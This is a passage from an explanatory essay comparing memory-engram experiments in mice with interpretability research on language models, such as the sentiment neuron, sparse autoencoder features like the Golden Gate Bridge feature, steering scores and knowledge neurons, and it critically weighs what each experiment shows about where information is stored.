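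The tagged cells' pattern of connections had survived the drug. Dentate cells send their output to CA3, the next stage of the hippocampus, and tagged dentate cells were more likely to connect to tagged CA3 cells than to untagged ones, with or without anisomycin. Ryan and his colleagues therefore proposed that the brain stores a memory in the pattern of connections between cells, and that strong synapses let ordinary cues reach those cells. Ryan's *Where is the engram*, a short account for general readers, describes changes in synaptic strength as making existing memories easier or harder to access without erasing them. *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, a follow-up from MIT, uses the term "silent engram" for a trace that light can bring back in full but natural cues cannot.

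The experiment is good evidence that something learned in context B survived the amnesia. In a further control, the researchers suppressed CA1 while the mice were receiving the shocks, and light on the dentate cells later evoked no recall. Since CA1 lies downstream of the dentate gyrus, active dentate cells are not enough for recall. Other parts of the circuit must also have been working normally during learning.

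It is less clear that the surviving information lies in the pattern of connections. Ryan's team measured the strength of synapses coming into the dentate cells, but shining light on those cells bypasses these synapses. They measured how often outgoing connections were present, not how strong they were, so stronger outgoing synapses might still account for the recall. The anisomycin also left some protein synthesis intact, since the cells could not otherwise have made channelrhodopsin. The slices came from trained mice, so the favoured connections may have existed before the training. A dentate cell that already excites a certain CA3 cell will tend to activate it during learning, and the method will then tag both.

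The tag itself raises another difficulty, one that resembles patching a whole vector into a language model. Channelrhodopsin is a lasting record of which cells were active during training, and the experimenters put it there. If 6% of cells are tagged, the selection can hold up to

H = −0.06 log₂ 0.06 − 0.94 log₂ 0.94 ≈ 0.33 bits per cell

or about 330 bits for every thousand cells. In an amnesic mouse, light may thus restore a combination of cells that the brain can no longer find by itself. In that case, only the path from those cells to the freezing would have to survive.

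Another of Ryan's experiments partly answers this. The team tagged the cells that were active in a harmless context A, gave the mice anisomycin, and later lit the cells during shocks, as in the false-memory experiment. The mice then froze in A without any light, as much as mice that had not received the drug, but not in a neutral chamber. Neither the light nor the shocks contained information about what A looks or smells like, so the mouse's brain must still have had a route from the sight and smell of A to enough of the tagged cells, through either connections formed during the first visit or wiring that had always favoured those cells.

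### Storage, retrieval and the index

A test of memory involves both storage and retrieval, because a stored trace has no effect on behaviour until it is retrieved. Semon called the process by which a cue reactivates an engram "ecphory". The philosopher Sarah Robins applied his distinction between the engram and ecphory to these experiments in 2018. In her view, optogenetics (the control of neurons with light) lets researchers act on the engram without ecphory, which gives them new ways to study false memories and forgetting.

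The same distinction limits what the experiments show about storage. Light replaces the cue, but the activity it starts must still spread through other parts of the brain before the mouse freezes, and that spread is part of retrieval. A successful trial shows that retrieval can start from the tagged cells, but it doesn't isolate the trace from everything else that retrieval needs. Ryan's results with amnesic mice suggest that forgetting is a loss of access to the trace rather than a loss of the trace itself, at least for this drug and this kind of memory, but they don't show where the trace is.

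According to the hippocampal index theory, which Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna put forward in 1986, the content of an experience is spread over the neocortex, and the hippocampus keeps an index of the cortical sites that were active together. Reactivating the index reactivates those sites, and with them the memory. The tagged dentate cells would then be triggers for the memory. However, the brain also has to store the index, as connections from certain hippocampal cells to certain places in the cortex. A hippocampal cell can thus trigger the content of a memory and also help store the index that leads to it.

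The index theory and the view that the dentate gyrus stores the memory both predict that shining light on the dentate cells will evoke the memory. But if someone changed the cortical sites and left the hippocampus alone, only the index theory predicts that the same light would evoke a different memory or none.

### Three conditions for an engram cell

Researchers in the field have agreed on conditions beyond evocation for showing that cells store a memory. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017), the cells must be active when the memory forms, the memory must fail to appear without them, and reactivating them must be enough to evoke it.

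The evidence on necessity is strongest in the amygdala. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2013) reviews experiments in which researchers raised the level of the protein CREB in a small share of amygdala neurons, making them more likely to take part in a fear memory. The researchers then trained the mice to fear a tone and killed those neurons with a toxin. The fear was gone in tests over the next 12 days, whereas killing a similar number of other neurons did not have this effect. The mice could learn the fear again, and a memory formed before the change in CREB survived, so the loss was specific to one memory rather than the result of general damage to the amygdala.

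Whether the dentate gyrus is necessary for recall depends on how many of its cells researchers silence. Denny and colleagues describe experiments in which silencing the whole dentate gyrus impaired learning but left recall intact, while silencing only the 6 to 9% of cells that had been active during learning impaired both. They see no contradiction and suggest asking under what conditions a region is necessary, rather than whether it is. Liu and colleagues had already pointed to a direct route from the entorhinal cortex to CA1 that could allow recall without the dentate gyrus. Sufficiency also depends on the number of cells, since activating most of the dentate gyrus impairs memory, while activating 4 to 6% of it can evoke a specific memory.

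But a unit can meet all three conditions without storing anything that it evokes, as unit g does in the eight-lamp network. Ryan and his colleagues also saw a gap in the conditions. They wrote that nobody had yet shown enduring physical changes in the tagged cells, and they offered the stronger synapses and additional spines as the missing proof. But in their amnesic mice, activating cells that lacked both still evoked the memory. The proposal about connections therefore matters a great deal to the storage claim, because it describes the lasting change that remains.

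Hardt and Sossin (2020), in *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research*, object to the word "engram" and to the inference from behaviour that it encourages. A mouse that freezes under the light may be afraid, or may be freezing without fear. Light makes all the tagged cells fire at once, whereas an animal exploring a chamber activates them in sequence, and natural recall reactivates a much smaller percentage of them. It is also unclear whether a memory recruits whole neurons or only some of their synapses, and calling the neurons "engram cells" obscures this question. Hardt and Sossin prefer the term "cell assembly (supporting memory)".

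The unnatural firing is evidence against the view that the effect reproduces ordinary recall. It is weaker evidence against the finding that activating the cells evokes something learned, because equally unnatural firing in cells that had been active in a harmless chamber did not make mice freeze. Denny and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found a complete engram or fully knows what one is, and they use the word for provisional claims about one component of a memory. They also think that calling the cells something else would make little difference. This understates the problem, because a name that implies storage makes it easy to forget that the experiments did not test storage.

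### One memory, many places

If activity in one region can evoke a memory, activity in others may too. Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, counted active cells in 247 regions of the mouse brain after fear conditioning and again after recall. They combined the counts into an index of how likely a region is to hold part of the memory, and 117 regions passed their statistical criteria. They also checked which regions had the same cells reactivated during recall more often than expected by chance. Then they tagged cells in 12 regions and stimulated them with light, one region at a time.

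Light evoked freezing from nine of the 12 regions. Two of these, CA1 and the basolateral amygdala, were already known. The other seven included parts of the thalamus and hypothalamus, an area of the frontal cortex and the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain. Light had no effect in the primary visual cortex, the touch area that serves the whiskers, or the mediodorsal thalamus. Natural recall had not reactivated cells above chance in any of these three. CA1 responded to pulses at 4 hertz but not at 20. Ryan's team had also evoked recall from CA1 at 4 hertz. The 2013 attempt to create a false memory there used the rate that suits the dentate gyrus, so its failure is weak evidence about what CA1 stores.

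If evoking recall from a region showed that the region stores the memory, all nine regions would store it. Roy and colleagues conclude instead that each holds part of it, in what they call an engram complex. They report that reactivating several regions at once with a drug evoked more recall than reactivating fewer. This fits Semon's idea of a distributed trace, and it answers critics who suppose that engram researchers look for one location. But the drug result would also fit if the nine regions lay along the same set of pathways, where stimulating several points has more effect than stimulating one. The periaqueductal gray helps to produce freezing itself, so a role in output is at least as likely as storage. Randomly labelled cells in these regions did not evoke freezing, but cells active while the mouse was being shocked are not a random selection, and may include those that drive its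 reaction.

### Forgotten memories and changing circuits

Mice, like people, soon forget what they learned in infancy. Power, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, trained 17-day-old mice with shocks. The mice remembered the shocks a day later, but after eight days they froze no more than mice that had never been shocked. When the mice were adults, at 63 days, shining light on the dentate cells tagged in infancy made the mice freeze. It also reactivated tagged cells in the amygdala and the cortex. Forgetting was not inevitable, since male mice whose mothers' immune systems had been activated during pregnancy still remembered the shocks after 15 days.

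Power and colleagues then used light to activate the cells tagged in one chamber during infancy while giving the adult mice shocks in another. Afterwards the mice froze in the first chamber without the light, and being there reactivated the tagged cells. The team describes this as permanently reinstating a lost memory. The fear may have come from the new shocks, so it is not clear that the old fear returned, but the chamber could again reactivate cells that had been active there 46 days earlier. Hardt and Sossin had doubted that hippocampal traces are so stable, since dendritic spines in the hippocampus disappear within 7 to 14 days. Either something more lasting than single spines preserved the link between the chamber and these cells, or the wiring of the young brain had predisposed the cells to respond to the chamber from the start.

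Brief experiences can also leave a silent trace. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, Wally, Nomoto and colleagues (2022) let mice explore two objects for six minutes, which is too short for them to remember the objects' positions the next day. The researchers then moved one object and used light to activate the connections to CA1 from CA3 cells tagged during the exploration. The mice spent more time with the moved object. This response is more informative than freezing, because the mice had to compare the present positions with the earlier ones. Activating cells tagged during a different event did not help them.

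A second short session a day later turned the weak memory into one that the mice could recall naturally, but not if they had received anisomycin in CA1 after the first session. This seems to conflict with Ryan's finding that the trace survives anisomycin. But Wally and colleagues tested whether the trace could support later learning, and did not try to evoke it with light after giving the drug. The trace may have survived in a form that a second session could not use, or it may have been lost, in which case Ryan's conclusion does not extend to every kind of memory.

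The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* summarises more recent experiments by Ko and colleagues on the new neurons that the dentate gyrus keeps producing in adulthood. As these neurons join the circuit, they reorganise the connections among tagged cells from the dentate gyrus through CA3 to CA1, and a memory of one particular place becomes more general. Preventing the growth of new neurons kept the memory precise, and promoting it made the memory general sooner. These results support the idea that connections determine a memory's content, and changing the circuit this way is closer to rewriting the weights in the eight-lamp network than using light alone. But new neurons also change how active the whole region is, and the experimenters did not choose which connections would change or predict a specific new memory from those changes.

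## A sentiment neuron and a Golden Gate Bridge feature

In an artificial network, unlike in a mouse, researchers can set one unit to an exact value and leave every connection as it was. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) did this with a language model at OpenAI, shortly before the transformer appeared. For their paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they spent about a month training the model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English text usually means the next character.

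The network was a type of LSTM, a design that reads one character at a time and updates a layer of units as it goes. This one had 4,096 units, each with a cell whose value c can persist for many steps:

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · u(t)

Here u(t) is a proposed new value. The gates f(t) and i(t), each between 0 and 1, determine how much of the old value stays and how much of the new one enters. The network computes all three from the current character and the previous outputs of its units. The value c carries information only about the text so far, although engineers often call it a memory cell.

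### One unit that tracks sentiment

Radford and colleagues then ran the network over reviews already labelled positive or negative, and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the final values of the cells. The training penalised the classifier for relying on many cells. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that the team noticed how few cells it used, and found one that tracked sentiment. On film reviews from IMDB, this cell's values fell into two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this cell's value classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 cells. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the cell represents almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains.

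Radford and colleagues also had the network write reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1. Reviews written at +1 praised a hammock and a pair of well-fitting trousers, while those written at −1 included a complaint about a blank package with no barcode. The control was imperfect, since one "negative" review called the product a great little item before describing how hard it was to fix to a crib. They suggest that the training data may be responsible, because it had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

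Choosing between +1 and −1 supplies only one bit of information, so the hammock and the barcode must have come from elsewhere. Some of the variety came from chance, because the model samples each character from its predicted probabilities, but those probabilities came from the weights. Some of the weights lead out of the sentiment unit and determine which characters become more likely when its value rises. If those weights count as part of the unit, it stores something about how satisfied customers write, but not the reviews themselves.

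Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim that one unit holds nearly all the sentiment information. They used the original weights and trained new classifiers, first without the sentiment neuron and then with that neuron alone.

| Reviews | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
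| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Amazon | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Leaving the neuron out lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on the first dataset accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of these classifiers did better than the sentiment neuron alone. A hundred units can carry more information than one, so this comparison favours the random groups, but it shows that information about sentiment is widespread in the layer.

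They conclude that a meaningful amount of sentiment information is "stored outside" the neuron, but they measured information that the network carries after reading a particular review. They also removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs and left it intact while the language model ran. Each unit's output feeds into the others at the next step, so the other units may have carried sentiment partly because the sentiment neuron had passed it to them. Testing whether the model needs the neuron would require holding it at a neutral value while the model reads or writes, which neither team reports doing.

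The label "sentiment" also slightly overstates what the neuron tracks. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every review in the Stanford dataset, the accuracy of a classifier using the final values of all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%. The final values therefore depend heavily on the last few words, which fits Radford and colleagues' description of the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment.

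### How a sparse autoencoder works

Few neurons have even this clear a meaning. Most respond to several unrelated things, and a single concept may involve many neurons, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for directions with clearer meanings. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's models.

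The autoencoder takes an activation vector x, and its encoder computes a value for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive value. The decoder then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ, one per feature, plus a constant vector b₀:

x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

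Training adjusts the e, b and d to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but 65% of them were never active in a test on ten million tokens. In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the residual stream activations, so up to 35% of the variance may lie outside the features.

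To clamp a feature, an experimenter replaces its value fᵢ(x) with a chosen number c. If the rest of the activation stays as it was, the result is

x̃ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

When the feature is inactive, fᵢ(x) is zero and clamping is simply steering with the vector dᵢ at strength c.

A feature thus has two vectors. The encoder vector eᵢ helps determine when the feature is active, and researchers name features by looking at the texts that activate them. Clamping injects the decoder vector dᵢ. Training connects the two vectors only by rewarding good reconstructions, and does not test the effect of injecting dᵢ into a text unrelated to the feature's name.

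Both vectors belong to the autoencoder, a separate network that the model does not use, so neither can be where the model stores anything.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In the largest autoencoder, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active feature, on average, when the model read the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

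The feature also activated, more weakly, for other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. To measure how well the name fits, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strong activations matched well and the weak ones less so. A critical commentary, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the feature's activations occur on text unrelated to the bridge. Both can be true, because weak activations can outnumber strong ones. The name describes the strong activations, which have the most influence on what the model does.

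Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They stress in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had named the feature based on texts that activate it, and then intervened in conversations where it was inactive. Clamping therefore tested the name, because its effect could have been unrelated to bridges.

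For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with the feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The model also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison describes asking for pet names for a pelican. The model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate", after the bridge's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

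### Where the facts about the bridge came from

Counting bits was enough to answer the question for the sentiment neuron, but not for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because clamping the feature injects a whole vector. But that vector was the same whatever the user asked, while the model mentioned the toll when the question was about money and the colour when it was about a bird. The model needed the question to select a suitable fact and weights to link the bridge with that fact, and clamping the feature did not supply those links.

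The vector also has no meaning apart from the weights that process it. If someone injected the same numbers into a network with the same architecture but different training, there would be no reason to expect output about San Francisco. So the vector doesn't contain the facts in the answers in a form that could produce them on its own.

The vector dᵢ may still contribute some of the facts about the bridge. By the middle of the model, earlier layers could have added the bridge's colour or city to the residual stream whenever its name appeared, and the autoencoder may have built these properties into dᵢ. The vector would then carry a few facts as well as trigger the recall of others. Testing whether it carries a given fact, such as the bridge's colour, would require changing the weights that supply that fact and repeating the same clamp.

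The three autoencoders provide another reason to doubt that features are places of storage. The smallest, with one million features, has one feature for San Francisco. This corresponds to two narrower features in the four-million version and eleven in the largest. The language model is the same in each case, so the increase does not reflect a change in where the model stores its knowledge of the city. A model can also know something for which the autoencoder has no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports finding features for only about 60% of them. A combination of general features may identify the others, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together would identify New York City.

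Clamping a feature for addition helps separate what the clamp supplies from what the model supplies. The feature is active on the names of functions that add numbers, even those that add only by calling another function that does. It is among the ten features that contribute most when the model works out the result of such code. The researchers gave the model a function that multiplies its two inputs, with the inputs 1 and 2, and clamped the feature to five times its maximum. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returns the sum. The feature could not have held the number 3, because the clamped value would be the same for any pair of inputs. The clamp changed which operation the model applied to the numbers in the prompt.

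The same paper describes a feature for errors in code. It responded to the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same typo in English directions. It also responded to other mistakes, such as division by zero. Turning the feature up made the model report an error, with line numbers, in a correct program. The researchers also turned it down, clamping it to −5 times its maximum on the program with the misspelling, and the model gave the result of the correct program. When they also added one more prompt symbol at the end, the model rewrote the program without the mistake.

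These results are stronger evidence that a feature plays a part in normal processing than the Golden Gate Bridge result is, because the feature was already active before it was clamped. But clamping it to −5 times its maximum does more than remove it, because the feature is already absent at zero and the encoder never produces a value below that.

### Input features and output features

The Golden Gate Bridge feature both detects the bridge and makes the model generate text about it. Some other features do only one of these things. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured detection and effect on output separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*.

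Both measures start with the tokens that a feature's decoder vector promotes. A transformer's last step multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The "logit lens" applies this step to a vector from earlier in the model, here the decoder vector dᵢ. The 20 tokens with the highest scores form a list ℓ.

The input score measures whether the tokens that activate a feature are on that list. The team takes between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and picks the token in each that activates it most. If T is the set of these tokens, then

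S_in = |{t in T : t is in ℓ}| / |T|

For the output score, they give the model a neutral beginning, "In my experience," and add ten times the value of the most active feature to the feature under test. They then find the listed token that has moved highest in the model's predictions. If it has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, its weighted probability is

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

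and the output score is the change in P:

S_out = P(with the intervention) − P(without it)

In a neutral context the second term is close to zero, so one run of the model per feature is enough. The intervention differs slightly from the clamp in the equation above, because the modified reconstruction replaces the whole activation and anything the autoencoder did not capture is lost.

Arad and colleagues chose 100 features at random from each layer of two Google models, Gemma-2 2B (2,600 features in total) and Gemma-2 9B (4,200). In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few features in any layer scored high on both.

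One feature in layer 8 of the smaller model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was only 0.000005. With the prompt "She saw a", moderate steering produced a sentence about a teacher that did not contain "primary". Strong steering made the model repeat "school", with an occasional "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 for "hair" and an input score of zero. Steering this feature at a suitable strength produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". At a higher strength, the model wrote only "hair".

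The "school" example suggests why a feature can detect one word and produce another. At each position, a language model predicts the next token, which is usually different from the current one. A feature in an early layer can indicate that the current word is "primary", and later layers then predict what usually follows. Injecting that feature makes the model write "school", as if the current word were "primary". Near the end of the model, a feature can act almost directly on the scores for the next token, and the tokens it promotes need not resemble anything in the input.

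A low output score therefore doesn't mean that a feature has no effect. The "primary" feature changed the text considerably, but toward words not on its list. The same limitation may explain part of the gap in the middle layers. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet and changes how the model describes itself, which a score based on one next token could easily miss.

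### What it adds when one feature does both

If a feature both responds to a concept and evokes it, the response shows that the direction is active when the concept occurs naturally, and the evoked effect shows that later layers react to that direction in a related way. Together, these findings make an artefact less likely, as the recordings from Electrode 17 did. But a trigger or a relay would also pass both tests, as unit g does in the eight-lamp network.

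Even the two scores together can mislead. Arad and colleagues examined features that were high on both, and found that the steered text often contained a companion of the word that the feature detects. A feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses". One for "long" produced "term", and one for "enter" produced "into". These companions were also on the lists of promoted tokens, lower down, which is why the output scores were high. The researchers checked this with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

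PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

This measure was higher between the top token in a feature's list and the tokens that steering produced when the feature had a high input score, regardless of its output score. So these features act largely like the "primary" feature. The model continues as if a word were present when it isn't, and the knowledge of what follows "contact" is in the weights that process it.

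### Better steering from better selection

Arad and colleagues tested whether they could select better features for steering by discarding those with low output scores. They had the models continue 50 neutral beginnings by up to 20 tokens and counted how many tokens from a feature's list appeared per text. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by roughly 0.4. Discarding features at random brought no significant improvement. The average in late layers was about 0.8 before any filtering, so the gain did not come only from choosing late layers.

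This result partly follows from the method, since the output score and the later count use the same list of tokens. AxBench, a benchmark Wu and colleagues published in 2025, is a more independent test. It pairs concepts with features from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B. Another language model gives each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, is fluent and addresses the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. Wu and colleagues had found sparse autoencoders worse than much simpler methods.

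| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues' rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns a steering direction from examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (trains a small addition to the weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
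| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is right relative to AxBench's own figures. But part of the gain came before any filtering, because their rerun scored higher than AxBench had reported. They suggest that the rerun sampled different instructions or that the rating model was unstable. Compared with their own unfiltered results, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed, while the other methods' scores cover the whole benchmark. The evidence that selection helps is good, but the comparison with trained methods is less reliable.

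Features with convincing names often failed to evoke what the names describe, which is the important result for claims about storage. Someone who judged features only by what activates them would have concluded that the model stores the word "primary" in the feature of that name. Judging by steering alone would have favoured features like "hair", which sit near the output and may pass on a result already computed in earlier layers.

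### Whether labels predict effects

Steering with named features has since become a practical tool. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen language models, provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of seven models. It describes two ways to choose a feature for steering. One compares average feature activations on texts with and without the desired property. The other has a language model label each feature based on the texts that activate it.

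In one of its examples, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features active in the faulty answer, found one associated with Chinese, and suppressed it while the model generated a new answer, which contained no Chinese. In another example, activating a feature for classical Chinese changed a story's style but kept its plot. The first example is better evidence because the feature was active when the fault occurred without intervention, and suppressing the feature removed the fault. It still doesn't show what first caused the model to switch languages, since Chinese words already in the answer would also activate the feature. Both examples were selected, so they don't show how often a feature's label predicts its effect.

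Bal (2026), an independent researcher, measures something close to this in the preprint *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a small artificial model where the right answers are known. The model compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and counted a feature as found if some decoder vector pointed in nearly the same or nearly the opposite direction as the feature. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 features (77%) had a matching unit that was never active when the feature was present. In a well-trained one, two of 22 (9%) did. Some of these features had almost perfect geometric matches.

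In some of these cases steering worked anyway. When a network has too few dimensions, it may represent two features that rarely occur together as opposite directions, d and −d. An autoencoder may then have one unit for both, with encoder and decoder vectors that point along d. Taking d to have length 1 and leaving out the offsets, the unit's value is

ReLU(d · d) = 1 for the first feature, and ReLU(d · (−d)) = 0 for the second

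The unit is therefore inactive when the second feature occurs, and removing it has no effect on that feature. But subtracting d from the activations moves them toward −d and evokes the second feature. Bal found five such pairs, in which steering through the unit was highly specific even though removing the unit changed nothing. An experimenter who used only steering would conclude that the unit stores a feature that never activates it.

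It is hard to say how common this is in real language models. Bal applied the same checks to a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using 83 hand-picked concepts. Only seven had a close match, and one of those matches was never active for its concept. With so few cases, the true proportion of close matches that are never active for their concept could be anywhere from under 1% to about 58%. The same few decoder vectors were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so choosing the nearest vector for a concept can give a poor label even before anyone tests its effects.

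## Neurons and layers said to hold facts

A sparse autoencoder is separate from the language model, but the neurons in the model's MLP blocks are part of it. Each neuron also has two vectors, one that determines when it is active and one that it writes into the residual stream. Both are made of the model's own weights, which remain when the model stops running. Researchers who say these neurons store facts therefore mean "store" literally, and they could be right.

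### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compare an MLP block to a memory in which a key retrieves a value. Leaving out the offsets, the block's output for an input x is

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The key kᵢ is the list of neuron i's incoming weights, and the value vᵢ is the list of its outgoing weights. The function f turns the match between input and key into the neuron's activation. The better the match, the more of vᵢ the neuron adds to the residual stream, but vᵢ itself doesn't depend on the input.

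Geva and colleagues studied a language model trained on Wikipedia, with 16 layers of 4,096 such neurons each. They chose 160 neurons at random and found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these and found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers, a neuron's sentence beginnings often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more likely to share a topic, such as television shows.

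The team interpreted each value by using the model's output matrix to turn it into a ranking of next words, as the logit lens does. For one neuron in layer 15, the top word is "part", and 92% of the 50 beginnings that activate the neuron most continue with that word, as in "owing in large part". Such close matches are rare. The team compared each value's top word with the word that followed the neuron's most activating beginning. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. A random word would match 0.0004% of the time, so the link is real, but the great majority of neurons don't show it in this form. The lower layers may also use different coordinates from the output, in which case the ranking would be a poor guide to their values.

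The "part" neuron stores a tendency to make "part" more likely after certain kinds of text, provided that its outgoing weights count as belonging to it. Those 1,024 numbers specify what the neuron writes, and they remain in place while it is inactive. Changing them would change what the same activity evokes, as with unit h in the eight-lamp network. If the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is right, researchers could study vectors that belong to the model and find them nearly as easy to interpret as an autoencoder's.

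Geva and colleagues found that a typical text activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. In 60% of the cases where a neuron's top word did match the layer's, the word was a very common one, such as "the" or "of". A layer could therefore store a fact, such as the capital of Ireland, in hundreds of neurons, none of which specifies it alone. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of spreading a concept over many units to work by Hinton and colleagues in 1986.

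### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for a handful of neurons behind each fact. They used BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks, in a version with 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __", they gave every neuron at the position of the blank a score. Let P(w) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value w and everything else is left to run as usual, and let w̄ be the neuron's normal value. The score is

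Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

The integral adds up the changes in probability as the neuron's value moves from zero to normal. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability that silencing that neuron alone would cause.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only those shared by most wordings of the same fact, and adjusted the required share of wordings until an average fact had between two and five neurons. The average across 27,738 facts was 4.13 neurons, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none.

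Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The team compared these with a similar number of neurons chosen only because they were very active. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%.

The drop partly results from how the team chose the neurons, since the score already measures the effect of silencing each one. Its size is more informative. The drop is relative, so an answer with a probability of 0.50 would typically fall to about 0.35 when its knowledge neurons are silenced. Therefore, either most of what supports the answer lies elsewhere, or other neurons can replace the silenced ones.

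A test on new sentences is better evidence that the neurons have a normal role in recall. Dai and colleagues collected web texts that mentioned both parts of a fact and masked the answer. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these texts, compared with 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject. For Ireland and Dublin, the two most activating sentences stated that Dublin is the capital and gave average activations of 6.36 and 5.77, while a sentence calling Dublin an iconic destination gave 1.27. This suggests that the neurons respond to the relation between the two names, not just to the names. The test doesn't show that the neurons supply the answer, because earlier parts of the model may already have computed "Dublin" by the top layers. A neuron that responded to that result and reinforced it would pass every test described so far.

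Dai and colleagues also changed weights. To replace an answer t with another answer t′, they altered the value vector of each knowledge neuron:

vᵢ := vᵢ − t + 8t′

Here t and t′ are BERT's vectors for the two words. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, while the same change to random neurons never succeeded. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons are active on the prompt and can influence the output. But the experimenters supplied the new content, as a large multiple of the new word's vector, and the edit could work whether or not the old value vector contained "Dublin".

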